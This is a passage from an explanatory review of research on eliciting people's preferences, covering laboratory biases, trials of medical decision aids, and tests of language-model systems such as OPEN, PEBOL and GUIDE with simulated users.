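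Monat proposes letting buyers define the scale from experience, for example by giving 0 to the highest price they can imagine paying and 10 to the best price they could hope for. The scale then stays fixed when the list changes, so the weights can stay fixed too. This works only if people's ratings of importance refer to those end points, and von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than other weights.

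Shoppers in a laboratory bought more when higher prices widened the range of prices on offer, as if each dollar mattered less. Part of the drift in stated weights may therefore reflect how people really choose rather than mistakes in filling in forms, whether or not they would endorse choosing that way on reflection.

### Attributes that gain weight when split

The weight people give an objective also depends on how much detail the attribute list gives it. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives with more detail received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options.

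*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* explains the effect with a model in which people start by giving every item on the list the same weight and then adjust too little. Even a small drift towards equal weights can change the advice in a close decision. If the renter's weights drift a tenth of the way, they become about 0.48, 0.30 and 0.21, and flat B stays ahead. If the form divides size into living space and bedroom space, equal weights would give those two items half the total, so the same drift produces 0.475 for rent, 0.295 for commute and 0.23 for size. Dividing that one item therefore puts flat C ahead of B, by 0.525 to 0.523.

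It is less clear how many individuals show this bias. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the earlier evidence consists of averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights however individuals weight the attributes. If one person gives two attributes weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both attributes average 0.5. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting an attribute sometimes raised its weight and sometimes lowered it. The proposed reason is that people's numbers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes and only partly how much each matters. Someone who always gives 100, 70 and 50 to their top three priorities will produce different weights whenever the list changes.

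### Two values for one state of health

Two methods can give different answers even when no one has made a mistake. Health economists commonly use one of two methods to score a state of health on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. One is the standard gamble, in which the best outcome is full health and the worst is death. The other is the time tradeoff, in which the patient says how many years of full health would be as good as a longer life in that state.

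The patient in Smith and Dyer's example values a life at its health level times the square root of its length in years. Sixteen years at a health level of 0.5 are therefore worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and sixteen years in full health are worth 4. If the patient judges gambles by their average value, they would accept the gamble at a 50% chance of full health, so the standard gamble gives 0.5. Four years in full health are also worth 2, so the patient would give up twelve of the sixteen years for full health, and the time tradeoff gives 4 ÷ 16 = 0.25.

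Both answers are correct, but they aren't interchangeable. An operation with a 40% chance of a cure and a 60% chance of death would be a bad choice for this patient, who needs at least a 50% chance of a cure. An adviser who used the time-tradeoff value would recommend it. Real patients may also dislike gambling with their lives or giving up any years, so a gap between their two answers can reflect both a legitimate difference between the questions and a reaction to how each one sounds.

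### What people forget to mention

Preference reversals and splitting bias come from questions with a fixed form, but omitted objectives are a problem for any adviser who relies on what a person volunteers. In the first study by Bond and colleagues, MBA students listed everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 and matched those to their own lists.

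The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list. The students' rankings suggest that many of these extra objectives were not trivial, although some may have been, since ticking a box takes little effort. On average, 1.4 of a student's top five objectives and 4.0 of the top ten had been missing from their own list. Of the 62, 71% had missed at least one of their top five, and 10% had missed their most important one.

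A master list can't show whether students had forgotten these objectives or adopted them when they read the list. In the later experiments by Bond and colleagues, prompting people with category names helped more than showing them sample objectives, so an assistant that offers a few examples of what other renters care about may be using one of the weaker methods.

### When giving reasons makes choices worse

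Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that asking people to explain their preferences can move those preferences away from expert opinion. In their first study, 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who first analysed their reasons for liking or disliking them agreed less with expert ratings than those who just gave their opinion. In the second, 243 students chose college courses. One group analysed their reasons, another rated every attribute of every course, and both made choices further from expert opinion than a control group did.

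The second study is evidence against both conversation and structured elicitation. Wilson and Schooler argue that giving reasons and rating attributes impair judgement in different ways. Giving reasons draws attention to whatever is easy to put into words, which may not be what makes a jam or a course good. Rating many attributes makes people's judgements of different options more similar.

Agreement with experts is a poor measure of whether people got what they wanted, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge a related objection, that attitudes people form after thinking about their reasons might be better informed and less impulsive. They reply that people left to themselves often form satisfactory preferences, and they found that analysing reasons made people less satisfied with what they had chosen. That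 result is more relevant to advice than the jam study because it relies on people's own judgement. Researchers have also reported less agreement with experts after deliberation in other tasks, but those studies extend the original idea and don't directly replicate the jam or course studies.

The tasks also differ from the decisions for which people most need advice. Tasting jam gives a person an immediate reaction that verbal reasoning can distort, but someone who has never compared pensions has little gut feeling about them to distort.

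### How much is noise

A person with fixed preferences will sometimes contradict themselves if they answer imprecisely. Suppose the renter with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compares the three flats in pairs, with the same noise as in the earlier Bayesian example (a temperature of 0.1). The flats score 0.50, 0.52 and 0.50, so each choice is close to a coin toss. About one time in four, the renter's answers will form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. An observer might conclude that the renter has no coherent preferences, even though the weights never changed.

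The same reasoning applies to test-retest reliability, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. The thrifty renter, whose weights are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, would choose A over B 71% of the time, and so would give the same answer twice only 59% of the time. For A and C, which are further apart, the renter would give the same answer twice 79% of the time. A choice experiment full of close pairs will therefore look unreliable even if everybody's weights are stable. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The student in the transcript always chose the safe bet but always priced the long shot higher, so the two questions consistently gave opposite rankings.

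Noise alone can't account for preference reversals, because random errors should produce reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which people truly prefer the safe bet with the same probability *p* under both questions, but sometimes answer wrongly. To fit the three experiments, *p* × (1 − *p*) would have to lie between 0.27 and 0.32, but it cannot exceed 0.25. Collins and James explain reversals by combining random choice with an effect of the response mode.

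Reversals also become less common in some settings, as Grether and Cox (1996) found in *The preference reversal phenomenon* when they tested the effects of incentives, repetition, feedback and markets. In repeated auctions, reversals are much smaller in dollar terms at final prices than at opening prices. This is more reassuring for economists studying markets than for someone choosing a flat or a cancer treatment, who may face the decision once and never learn what the other option would have been like.

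A more useful reply for advisers is that unstable weights often lead to the same recommendation. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, only one revised weight in 40 was right, but the errors changed the best option in only three cases. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, tested this with decisions people defined for themselves. They had 407 volunteers, mostly students, enter three jobs they might take and up to five attributes they cared about, then weight the attributes by five methods. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of people. Among direct rating, swing weighting, tradeoffs and a simple ratio method, any two agreed on the top job for at least 80% of people.

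If the methods had picked jobs at random, all five would have agreed about once in 81 cases. But this comparison makes their agreement look more impressive than it is, because people rated the jobs on each attribute only once and all five methods used those ratings. Where one job was better on nearly everything, it would have ranked first with any weights. For the remaining 31%, which job ranked first depended on the questionnaire.

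Methods can agree much less when the weights themselves matter. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1991), Borcherding and colleagues had 200 people weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, the weights people gave by putting a money value on each attribute did not correlate with those from any of the other three methods.

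Asking by more than one method can therefore show an adviser how far to trust a recommendation. If swing weights and tradeoff questions both put flat B first, the adviser can stop asking. If the results differ, the adviser can show the renter the two flats and the two sets of weights and ask which looks right. Averaging the answers would be a mistake when they share a bias. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulates people whose weights are noisy but right on average, and finds that ratio judgements then beat a bare ranking of the attributes at some levels of error. Range neglect breaks that assumption by pushing everyone's weights in the same direction.

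### Whether conversation escapes the problem

In conversation, an assistant may also ask for a price ("How much more would you pay to live closer?") or a choice ("Would you rather be close or have more space?"). If these forms shift answers in different directions on a questionnaire, they probably do so in a chat as well, although these experiments did not test open conversation. The assistant chooses the form without recording it, and an unlucky choice of wording early on could determine the recommendation. Language models' estimates of people's preferences can also contradict each other, which adds a second source of error.

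Other weaknesses are specific to structured elicitation, which can ask people for a number whose meaning changes when a flat is added to the list, or ask them to divide 100 points among items that a designer has split in two. Conversation has looser versions of both problems, since "rent matters most to me" also leaves out the range of rents, and a topic that takes up ten messages may seem more important than one that takes up two. But an assistant can respond to "rent matters most" by asking what the person would pay for a particular flat, whereas software that receives a weight of 0.7 will usually multiply by it without asking anything further.

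The case for structure is strongest when an adviser uses the numbers to start a discussion. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 students from their third experiment and explained how their choices and prices conflicted. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more after hearing how a trader could use the conflict to take their points. The interviewers became more directive with students who resisted, so some of the nine may have given in without changing their minds. The other two refused to change either answer and insisted that both reflected how they felt. An adviser who asked each student only one question would have had no reason to suspect a conflict.

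## Randomised trials of decision aids

Medical researchers have tried structured questions on thousands of people, many of them facing a real decision. They usually build the questions into a patient decision aid, a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between options when none is best for everybody. An aid gives information, such as how often surgery and radiotherapy cure a cancer and how often each has side effects. It also includes values clarification, which helps patients work out how much those outcomes matter to them. This can be as loose as an invitation to think about what matters, or as formal as a set of weights that software multiplies and adds up.

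### Decision aids against usual care

Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled 209 trials in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). The trials covered 71 different decisions and had 107,698 participants. Each trial compared a group that got a decision aid with a group that got usual care, which could mean general information, a leaflet on another topic or nothing.

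| Outcome | Decision aid compared with usual care | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice that fits the person's values | 1.75 times as likely (95% CI 1.44 to 2.13) | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 | High |
| Feeling unclear about one's values, out of 100 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 | High |
| Decision regret, out of 100 | No difference (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | 22 | High |

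A decision aid provides information and values clarification together, so comparing it with usual care can't show which of them helped. The first row is therefore weaker evidence for helping people weigh their values than it appears.

The outcome also mixes knowledge with whether people's choices fit their values. In the previous edition of the review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) pooled ten trials, eight of which used a measure that requires a person to score above the midpoint of a knowledge test and to choose in line with their general attitude to the option. Suppose that 80% of people choose in line with their attitude with or without an aid, and that the aid raises the share who pass the knowledge test from 40% to 70%. If passing the test is independent of choosing consistently, the share who do both rises from 32% to 56%. That is a risk ratio of exactly 1.75, although nobody's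 choice fits their values any better than before.

Something like this may have happened. Six other trials in the 2017 edition measured how well choices matched values, without counting knowledge, and found no difference between the groups overall. Their results varied too much to pool, and in one trial the aid did bring choices into line with values sooner. Some decisions also leave little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* cites a trial in which 94.2% of people with an aid chose consistently with their values, compared with 92.7% without one.

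A general attitude is also very different from a judgment about a tradeoff. A pregnant woman who feels positive about a screening test and takes it counts as having chosen in line with her values, regardless of how she would have weighed an earlier diagnosis against the risk of a miscarriage.

Decision aids don't always leave patients better informed. In *Effect of a patient decision aid on shared decision making* (2026), 38 thyroid cancer patients who used an aid and 35 who received usual care had the same average score on a knowledge test and gave their decisions almost equal ratings. A trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

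### Testing the values exercise on its own

The 2021 review by Witteman and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of structured elicitation. It includes only trials that tested a values clarification method separately from the rest of the aid. The comparison groups had no such exercise, or had only an implicit one, such as a clear description of the options. The review covers 33 articles with trials of 43 methods, from lists of pros and cons to choice experiments.

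The exercises helped a little. About four fewer people in every hundred made a choice that conflicted with their stated values (95% CI 2 to 6). Decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for feeling uncertain, uninformed, unclear about one's values or unsupported, fell by 0.20 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 15 points on a 100-point scale, that is a drop of 3 points.

Multicriteria decision analysis did better on congruence than the other methods (P = 0.01). In this review, the term covers methods in which patients state how much each attribute matters and a model calculates how well each option fits. These methods resemble the renter's weighted score, so this result is the most direct support in the trials for using an explicit preference model.

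But few trials support it. Only 11 of the 43 reported how many people chose against their values. The review's table of findings lists eight articles on decision analysis and mentions congruence for two of them. One, on parents deciding about a flu vaccine, found no effect. The other, in which 1,731 adults imagined having colon cancer, found an improvement, and Witteman was its lead author too. The reviewers warn that hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main results.

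The review offers less support for the idea that people have to face tradeoffs explicitly. Methods that required this did not differ significantly from methods that didn't. There was also no significant difference between methods that did and didn't show people the implications of their values, though 11 trials may be too few to detect one. But in the five studies that compared exercises directly with each other, showing people how the options fitted their values led to somewhat better outcomes. So people may benefit less from weighing the tradeoffs than from being shown how well each option fits their values.

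### Open discussion in the trials

Five of the articles tested open discussion, in which the patient talks through what matters, sometimes with a list of topics.

| Participants | Effects of the discussion |
|---|---|
| 306 people with chronic lung disease, discussing end-of-life care | Better communication |
| 99 people with advanced gastrointestinal cancer | Better communication about future care, more distress, no change in decisional conflict |
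| 894 women with heavy periods, choosing a treatment | Less use of a more invasive treatment, higher satisfaction, lower costs, longer consultations |
| 700 women with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer, considering a gene test | More weight on the test's drawbacks and less on its benefits, no change in intention to take it |
| 60 women over 70, with relatives or friends who might decide for them | Agreement improved or not, depending on the statistic |

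None of these trials compared discussion with a structured exercise, the comparison that matters most for an AI adviser. The review's summary also doesn't report whether patients' choices matched their values in any of the five trials, but Stacey and colleagues list the gene-test trial among those that measured this, with no difference between groups.

Witteman and colleagues note that the discussion trials did not produce strong results, and suggest that an unhurried, high-quality conversation may be hard to achieve. Time, at least, is less of a problem for a chat assistant than for a doctor. The trial of women with heavy periods also offers encouraging evidence for conversation. Information alone did not change their treatment choices, but adding a discussion did, and it left them more satisfied.

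A structured exercise might also work by improving the conversation that follows it. *Advancing Knowledge of Values-Clarification Processes During Complex Decision-Making Among Older Adults* (Cole, Deal and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot trial of this idea with 44 people with advanced cancer. One group answers seven questions about what matters most and least in a treatment, then receives a summary with matching questions to ask the doctor. The other group gets a general guide to talking with doctors. Everyone then has two consultations with medical students playing oncologists. The student raises the patient's values in one consultation and discusses them in the other only if the patient brings them up. The sessions ended in December 2024, and the published protocol contains no results.

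### When the exercise supplies the yardstick

Values congruence is a circular measure when patients follow the option that the exercise calculated from their own ratings, so a harmful exercise can look helpful.

Suppose patients are choosing between two treatments, and 85% would pick the one that suits them without any help. An exercise uses patients' ratings to recommend a treatment, but its questions are poor and it recommends the wrong one to 20% of them. Everyone who sees the recommendation follows it, so 100% of their choices are congruent with their ratings. The comparison group gives the same ratings but never sees a recommendation. If their mistakes are independent of the exercise's mistakes, 71% of their choices match their ratings (0.85 × 0.80 when both are right, plus 0.15 × 0.20 when both are wrong). The trial would show an improvement from 71% to 100%, even though the share of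 patients with the treatment that suits them had fallen from 85% to 80%.

Many studies are open to this problem. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (Van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies that compared people's choices with the option their answers to the exercise predicted. Only two of these measured the intended choice both before and after the exercise. In one, patients' choices matched the predicted option more often afterwards even though they weren't shown any results from their ratings, so they can't simply have been following a recommendation. Van Til and colleagues call the evidence on effectiveness limited and mixed.

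Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) handle the problem better in *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, which tested 11 strategies in six online experiments about colon cancer. In the sixth, 2,033 people first said whether they would rather die or live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that empties the bowel into a bag. They then imagined choosing between two treatments, one with a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other with an additional 4% chance of death.

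| Exercise before stating a preference | Preferred the treatment that conflicted with their earlier answer |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Ordinary rating scales | 23% |
| Dividing a fixed budget of points, or seeing which treatment fitted their answers | 17–18% |
| Both of these | 14% |

Choices were judged against an answer people gave before they saw any exercise, so the improvement from 22% to 14% wasn't guaranteed by the way it was measured. Without an exercise, 22% of people failed to apply a preference they had just stated. A model that does the calculation can catch this kind of mistake. But the two treatments differed in only one respect, so a single answer was enough to determine the better one. The experiment doesn't show that a model would do as well when the person has to trade off five attributes whose weights are uncertain.

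It makes sense that ordinary rating scales fail, because they let people rate everything as important. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 family-practice patients, the median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for suffering as little as possible. Such ratings don't help anyone choose between a treatment that prolongs life and one that makes it more comfortable.

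Judging a decision aid against patients' earlier answers also has a drawback, because people may change their minds for good reasons. Fagerlin, Pignone and colleagues (2013), in *Clarifying values: an updated review*, describe patients with early prostate cancer who used a decision aid. Within a few hours, almost all of them changed which attributes they said affected their decision, although they had already talked to two specialists. If the aid had helped these patients realise what they cared about, a score based on their earlier answers could count that as a failure.

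The choice of exercise also affects the stated values against which a decision is judged. In a randomised trial with men considering prostate cancer screening, a choice experiment made them slightly less likely to name the risk of dying as the most important attribute, while a rating and ranking exercise made them put more importance on it. Neither changed how many intended to be screened. The same decision could therefore count as congruent with a man's values after one exercise and incongruent after the other. This result is consistent with the laboratory finding about question formats.

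Measuring decision regret avoids the circularity, because regret depends on how patients feel later and not on a calculation from their ratings. Structured exercises reduced regret in two trials with prostate cancer patients, though in one the benefit appeared only after a year. They made no difference to regret in a trial on treatments for abnormal bleeding or in one on prenatal testing. A more direct test would be whether patients got the health outcomes they had said they preferred, but according to Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*, none of the studies in the 2024 review measured this.

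### Feeling clear and choosing consistently

People can make choices that fit their values better without feeling clearer about those values. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024), 282 members of a Dutch research panel who had experience of a different cancer imagined having early lung cancer. They read the same information about surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, two treatments with about equal chances of survival. One group then went straight to a survey, and another ranked six attributes first.

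The third group did an adaptive conjoint exercise. They compared 12 pairs of imaginary treatments, and the software used their earlier answers to make the two treatments in each pair similarly appealing. Afterwards they saw which attributes had mattered most to them, but not which real treatment fitted best.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the conjoint exercise did not make people feel clearer or less conflicted. Average decisional conflict was 24.6 out of 100 after the exercise and 20.2 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perceived clarity was above 80 in all three groups, which left little room for improvement. Yet the odds that people preferred the treatment that fitted their values were 2.4 times as high in the conjoint group as in the group with no exercise.

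That last result is weaker than it looks. Yılmaz and colleagues had not planned to measure congruence and devised the measure after collecting the data. For the conjoint group, they inferred the expected treatment from the attribute that scored highest in the exercise. For the other two groups, they used the top-ranked attribute, or the second if survival came first, and people with no exercise ranked the attributes only after stating their preference. The two groups scored by rankings did not differ significantly. The conjoint exercise may therefore have helped people choose, or it may have measured their values better than a ranking does. Better measurement would also be useful to an adviser, but it would not mean that patients had made better choices.

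The exercise also seems to have changed what people wanted. On a scale from 0 (surgery) to 10 (radiotherapy), the average preference was 6.3 with no exercise, 6.1 after ranking and 5.0 after the conjoint exercise. (The article's text reverses the direction at one point.) The researchers suggest that the comparisons made people notice the main advantage of surgery, which is greater certainty that the cancer has gone. They might equally have made that advantage seem more important than it otherwise would have.

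In an exploratory analysis, people who considered themselves bad with numbers felt less conflicted after the conjoint exercise than with no exercise, while those who considered themselves good with numbers felt more conflicted. This goes against the natural assumption that structured questions suit people who are good with numbers.

The colon cancer experiments showed the opposite pattern for simpler exercises. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons reduced decisional conflict but didn't make choices more consistent with people's values. Together, the two studies suggest that an adviser shouldn't judge its success by how confident people feel afterwards.

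### Shopping aids

Researchers can use online shops to test similar tools without relying on people's own ratings. In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) had people shop for a tent and a stereo in a simulated store. Some could use a recommendation agent that listed the best-fitting products after they entered how important each attribute was and the minimum levels they would accept. Many of the products were dominated, meaning that another product was better in at least one respect and worse in none.

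Shoppers who used the agent examined fewer products in detail and were less likely to buy a dominated one. Buying a dominated tent is a mistake whatever the shopper's priorities, so this measure isn't circular. But it reveals little about whether the agent got anyone's tradeoffs right, because almost any sensible weights would rule out the dominated tents, just as they ruled out the inferior bullets in Denver. A second result is more relevant to tradeoffs. When the researchers later offered shoppers the chance to swap their purchase for another product, fewer of those who had used the agent did so. However, the study compared the agent with unaided browsing, not with a salesperson who asked good questions.

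In *Preference Construction and Persistence in Digital Marketplaces*, Häubl and Murray (2003) varied which attributes the agent asked about. Those attributes then had more influence on what people bought, and the influence persisted in a later choice they made without the agent.

Medical value elicitation exercises could make patients care less about whatever the exercise leaves out, because patients rarely decide what is on the list. Van Til and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, and only three let participants add their own attributes. Similarly, a renter whose form asks about rent, commute and size might come to care less about living near their sister, and a trial would then score their choice of home as a perfect match with their values.

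## Tests with simulated users

Trials of decision aids rely on measures such as values congruence because nobody can check which treatment would have suited a patient best. With simulated users, researchers can calculate the regret of every recommendation because they set the user's weights themselves. They hide these weights from the adviser and have a program answer the adviser's questions according to them.

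Simulation also makes comparisons fairer, because the same invented renter can consult ten advisers without learning from earlier sessions. It also lets developers test early versions without exposing real people to them. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) warn that a dialogue system may fail if it launches without extensive training, even on a platform with millions of users. They train a model to ask film fans general questions before specific ones, and test it on a second language model that looks up each answer in a written profile and replies that it doesn't know if the answer isn't there.

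Simulated users like these are easier to advise than people. They never get bored, and they answer from the same profile however the adviser words the question. None of them behave like the students who chose the safe bet and then put a higher price on the long shot. Success with them shows that a system can recover preferences that already exist and don't change.

### Two systems from 2024

Current systems build on OPEN and PEBOL, two systems from 2024. In both, a language model talks with the user while a statistical model tracks what the user wants.

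Handa and colleagues designed OPEN to learn what news a person likes to read. GPT-4 lists ten features an article might have, such as whether it discusses science. A statistical model holds many guesses about how much the person cares about each feature and picks the pairwise comparison with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then turns the comparison into an ordinary question, with invented articles as examples.

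OPEN's test used real people, about 40 for each version. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. OPEN's weights predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions, on a measure that rewards learning quickly. Conversation did better in one comparison, where GPT-4 made the predictions and did better after asking its own open-ended questions than after pairwise ones.

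Participants also ranked the ten features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. OPEN's learned weights predicted them better, which is unsurprising because renters who all rank rent first can be best suited to three different flats.

*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) describes PEBOL, which estimates directly how much the user would like each item, without using weights. Suppose the user is choosing a film and says yes to a children's film. A small language model scores how well each film's description fits that answer, and might give *The Lion King* 0.9 and *Titanic* 0.1. PEBOL adds the score to the film's count of likes and one minus the score to its count of dislikes, both of which start at 1. *The Lion King* now has 1.9 likes and 1.1 dislikes, so its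 estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.63, while that of *Titanic* falls to 0.37. For its next question, PEBOL picks a film whose estimate is high or still uncertain, and asks about some aspect of it.

In the test, GPT-3.5 simulated 100 users, each of whom liked exactly one item out of 100 and could answer only yes or no. After ten questions, each system recommended ten items and scored 1 if the right one came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on, or 0 if it was missing. Guessing at random would average 0.03. For restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, against 0.17 for the best language model on its own. For recipes, the averages were closer, at 0.17 and 0.16.

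A simulated user who likes only one restaurant has no tradeoffs to make, so the test is closer to Twenty Questions. PEBOL did best because it avoided repeating questions and didn't focus too early on whatever got the first yes. When Austin and colleagues stopped giving PEBOL the list of aspects it had already asked about, one version's score for restaurants fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

### How GUIDE chooses its questions

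GUIDE, from September 2026, keeps OPEN's idea of explicit weights and adds more ways to ask about them. Tiwari and colleagues tested it on investment portfolios, where many clients wouldn't know which attributes to mention.

Before any client arrives, a developer defines a few starting attributes, each combining measured features such as volatility and the share held in bonds. GUIDE also takes starting weights from a national survey of investors. An algorithm finds rules describing groups that differ from the average, such as older investors with shorter time horizons, and the developer can accept, edit or drop each rule.

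The conversation begins with a discovery phase of at least two turns, in which GUIDE looks for attributes that matter to the client but aren't on its list. If a client brings up sustainability, for example, the language model proposes a new attribute and names the measured features it depends on. GUIDE adds the attribute only if the data contain those features, no existing attribute covers them, and they don't conflict with each other.

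GUIDE then moves on to the weights. It keeps 200 guesses about them, each with its own probability. It can ask the client to choose between two portfolios, to say which of two attributes matters more, or to confirm a rule such as a ceiling on risk. It scores each possible question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It adjusts the scores to avoid asking the same type of question repeatedly, then picks the question with the highest score. The language model puts the question into words only after it has been picked. If a new attribute comes up, GUIDE can return to discovery.

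Clients can also write whatever they like. When someone writes "I can't afford to lose this money", the language model scores how strongly the remark counts for or against each attribute. GUIDE then raises the probability of the guesses that fit the remark and lowers the probability of the others, but limits how far one remark can move them. This step does the most to combine conversation with structured elicitation. A misread remark will distort the weights, but a developer can see when this happens.

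GUIDE can stop once the ranking has been stable for several turns. Before it recommends a portfolio, it tests the top-ranked one with a few comparisons chosen to dislodge it. If that portfolio stays on top, GUIDE recommends the portfolio with the highest average score across the 200 guesses and also names the runner-up.

Explicit models make some mistakes easier to find. In the published example, a higher weight on "risk tolerance" favours safer portfolios, but in the survey data used to set the starting weights, people who are more willing to take risks score higher on risk tolerance. If the description is accurate, an investor who is willing to take risks would start with weights that favour safer portfolios. The mistake may only be in the description, but the same confusion inside a language model would be much harder to spot.

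### Five investors and 75 portfolios

Every system chose from the same 75 portfolios, which a language model had generated from data on the Fidelity and Vanguard websites. Claude Sonnet 5 played five invented investors: an aggressive young one, a balanced one in mid-career, a conservative retiree, one who cared about sustainability and one who wanted to invest globally. It expressed their hidden weights in words without revealing the numbers. Each system interviewed each investor 50 times, for 15 turns each time, and recommended a portfolio after every turn.

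The table shows average regret, including results for two reduced versions of GUIDE that could ask only pairwise questions:

| Turn | OPEN | PEBOL | GUIDE, pairwise only, no discovery | GUIDE, pairwise only | Full GUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.279 | **0.278** |
| 3 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.281 | 0.082 | **0.071** |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.237 | 0.042 | **0.038** |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.126 | **0.025** | 0.056 |
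| 10 | 0.457 | 0.392 | 0.085 | **0.026** | 0.071 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.081 | **0.027** | 0.081 |

By turn 5, GUIDE's regret was more than 90% lower than either older system's. Some of this gap may come from the language models, since GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other two on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

Most of GUIDE's improvement seems to come from discovering attributes. The survey's starting weights made no visible difference by themselves. A version with neither discovery nor survey weights began at 0.442 and ended at 0.077, about the same as the version with only the survey weights. Tiwari and colleagues credit both components for GUIDE's strong start, but they didn't test discovery without the survey weights.

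GUIDE's regret more than doubled between turns 5 and 15, ending at three times that of the version that asked only pairwise questions. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to competition between question types. A type that GUIDE hasn't used for a while can look informative and then disturb weights that were already about right. In normal use, GUIDE would stop when it detected a plateau, but the test made every system continue for all 15 turns. For a conversation with no natural end, the pairwise-only version looks like the better choice.

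The evidence for GUIDE is much weaker against plain language models, which are the most relevant comparison for chat assistants. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each interviewed the same investors in two ways, with open-ended questions and with pairwise comparisons. The results appear as curves for each investor but not in the table of averages, so the large gaps in that table compare GUIDE with older structured systems, not with conversation. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner than the plain models for the aggressive young investor and the retiree. For the other three investors, Tiwari and colleagues describe its performance only as consistent and competitive.

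The investors also suited GUIDE unusually well because their hidden scores were weighted sums, the form GUIDE assumes. GUIDE can handle other preferences, such as those of a parent who doesn't care about shortening a commute below 25 minutes, if someone builds a feature in advance that captures them. The test couldn't show how well GUIDE works without such a feature. Running each interview 50 times averages out luck but doesn't add new kinds of investor.

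A more serious concern is that GUIDE treats choices, attribute comparisons and free remarks as evidence about a single set of weights. In laboratory experiments, people's choices and ratings often imply different weights. The simulated investors' answers can't conflict in this way, because they all come from the same hidden numbers. If mixing question types caused problems even with simulated investors, it could well cause more with real clients.

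### An interview followed by comparisons

A language model could also interview the person first, with pairwise comparisons then used to refine the results. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) tried this in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, using about 95,000 property listings from Madrid, each described by 12 features. Unlike GUIDE, their system doesn't assume that a home's score is a weighted sum. The interview only provides a starting point for a more flexible statistical model.

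After the interview, the language model lists the renter's limits, such as a maximum rent. In one version, it also sets a weight for each feature. In another, it only ranks the features, and the software draws weights at random, allowing larger ones for higher-ranked features. The software uses these weights to decide five imaginary comparisons, and the simulated renter then decides 25 more. The score is the share of pairs among 50 test homes that the system puts in the right order, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

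| Starting weights | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| The interviewing model's own numbers | 0.488 |
| The same hand-made weights for every renter | 0.605 |
| Random draws based on the interviewing model's ranking | 0.613 |

When the language model set the weights itself, the system did no better than chance, even after 25 comparisons. Eichelbeck and colleagues think that confident but wrong weights misdirected the system and that it never recovered. An assistant that turns a conversation into weights without telling the user could make the same mistake.

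The interview's benefit is less clear. The 25% improvement that Eichelbeck and colleagues highlight in their abstract is the ranking version's gain over the version that used the model's own numbers. The ranking version scored less than one percentage point higher than hand-made weights set without the interview, a difference well within the margin of error. The hand-made weights may have done so well because they favoured low prices, which all four invented renters probably wanted.

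The published formula for the random draws also centres every weight on zero, so it determines how large a weight can be but not whether it is positive or negative. A renter who ranks rent first is as likely to start with weights that favour expensive homes as with weights that favour cheap ones. The ranking may have beaten the model's own numbers mainly because it committed the system to weaker assumptions about the renter.

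The results also depended on how the renters were simulated. The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and every version generally did worse with an open-weight model in its place. With renters that followed a formula, the version with hand-made weights scored 0.556 rather than 0.605. Even in the best case, the system ordered nearly four in ten pairs wrongly, which is a high error rate for a decision as expensive as choosing a home.

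### Finding the attributes that matter

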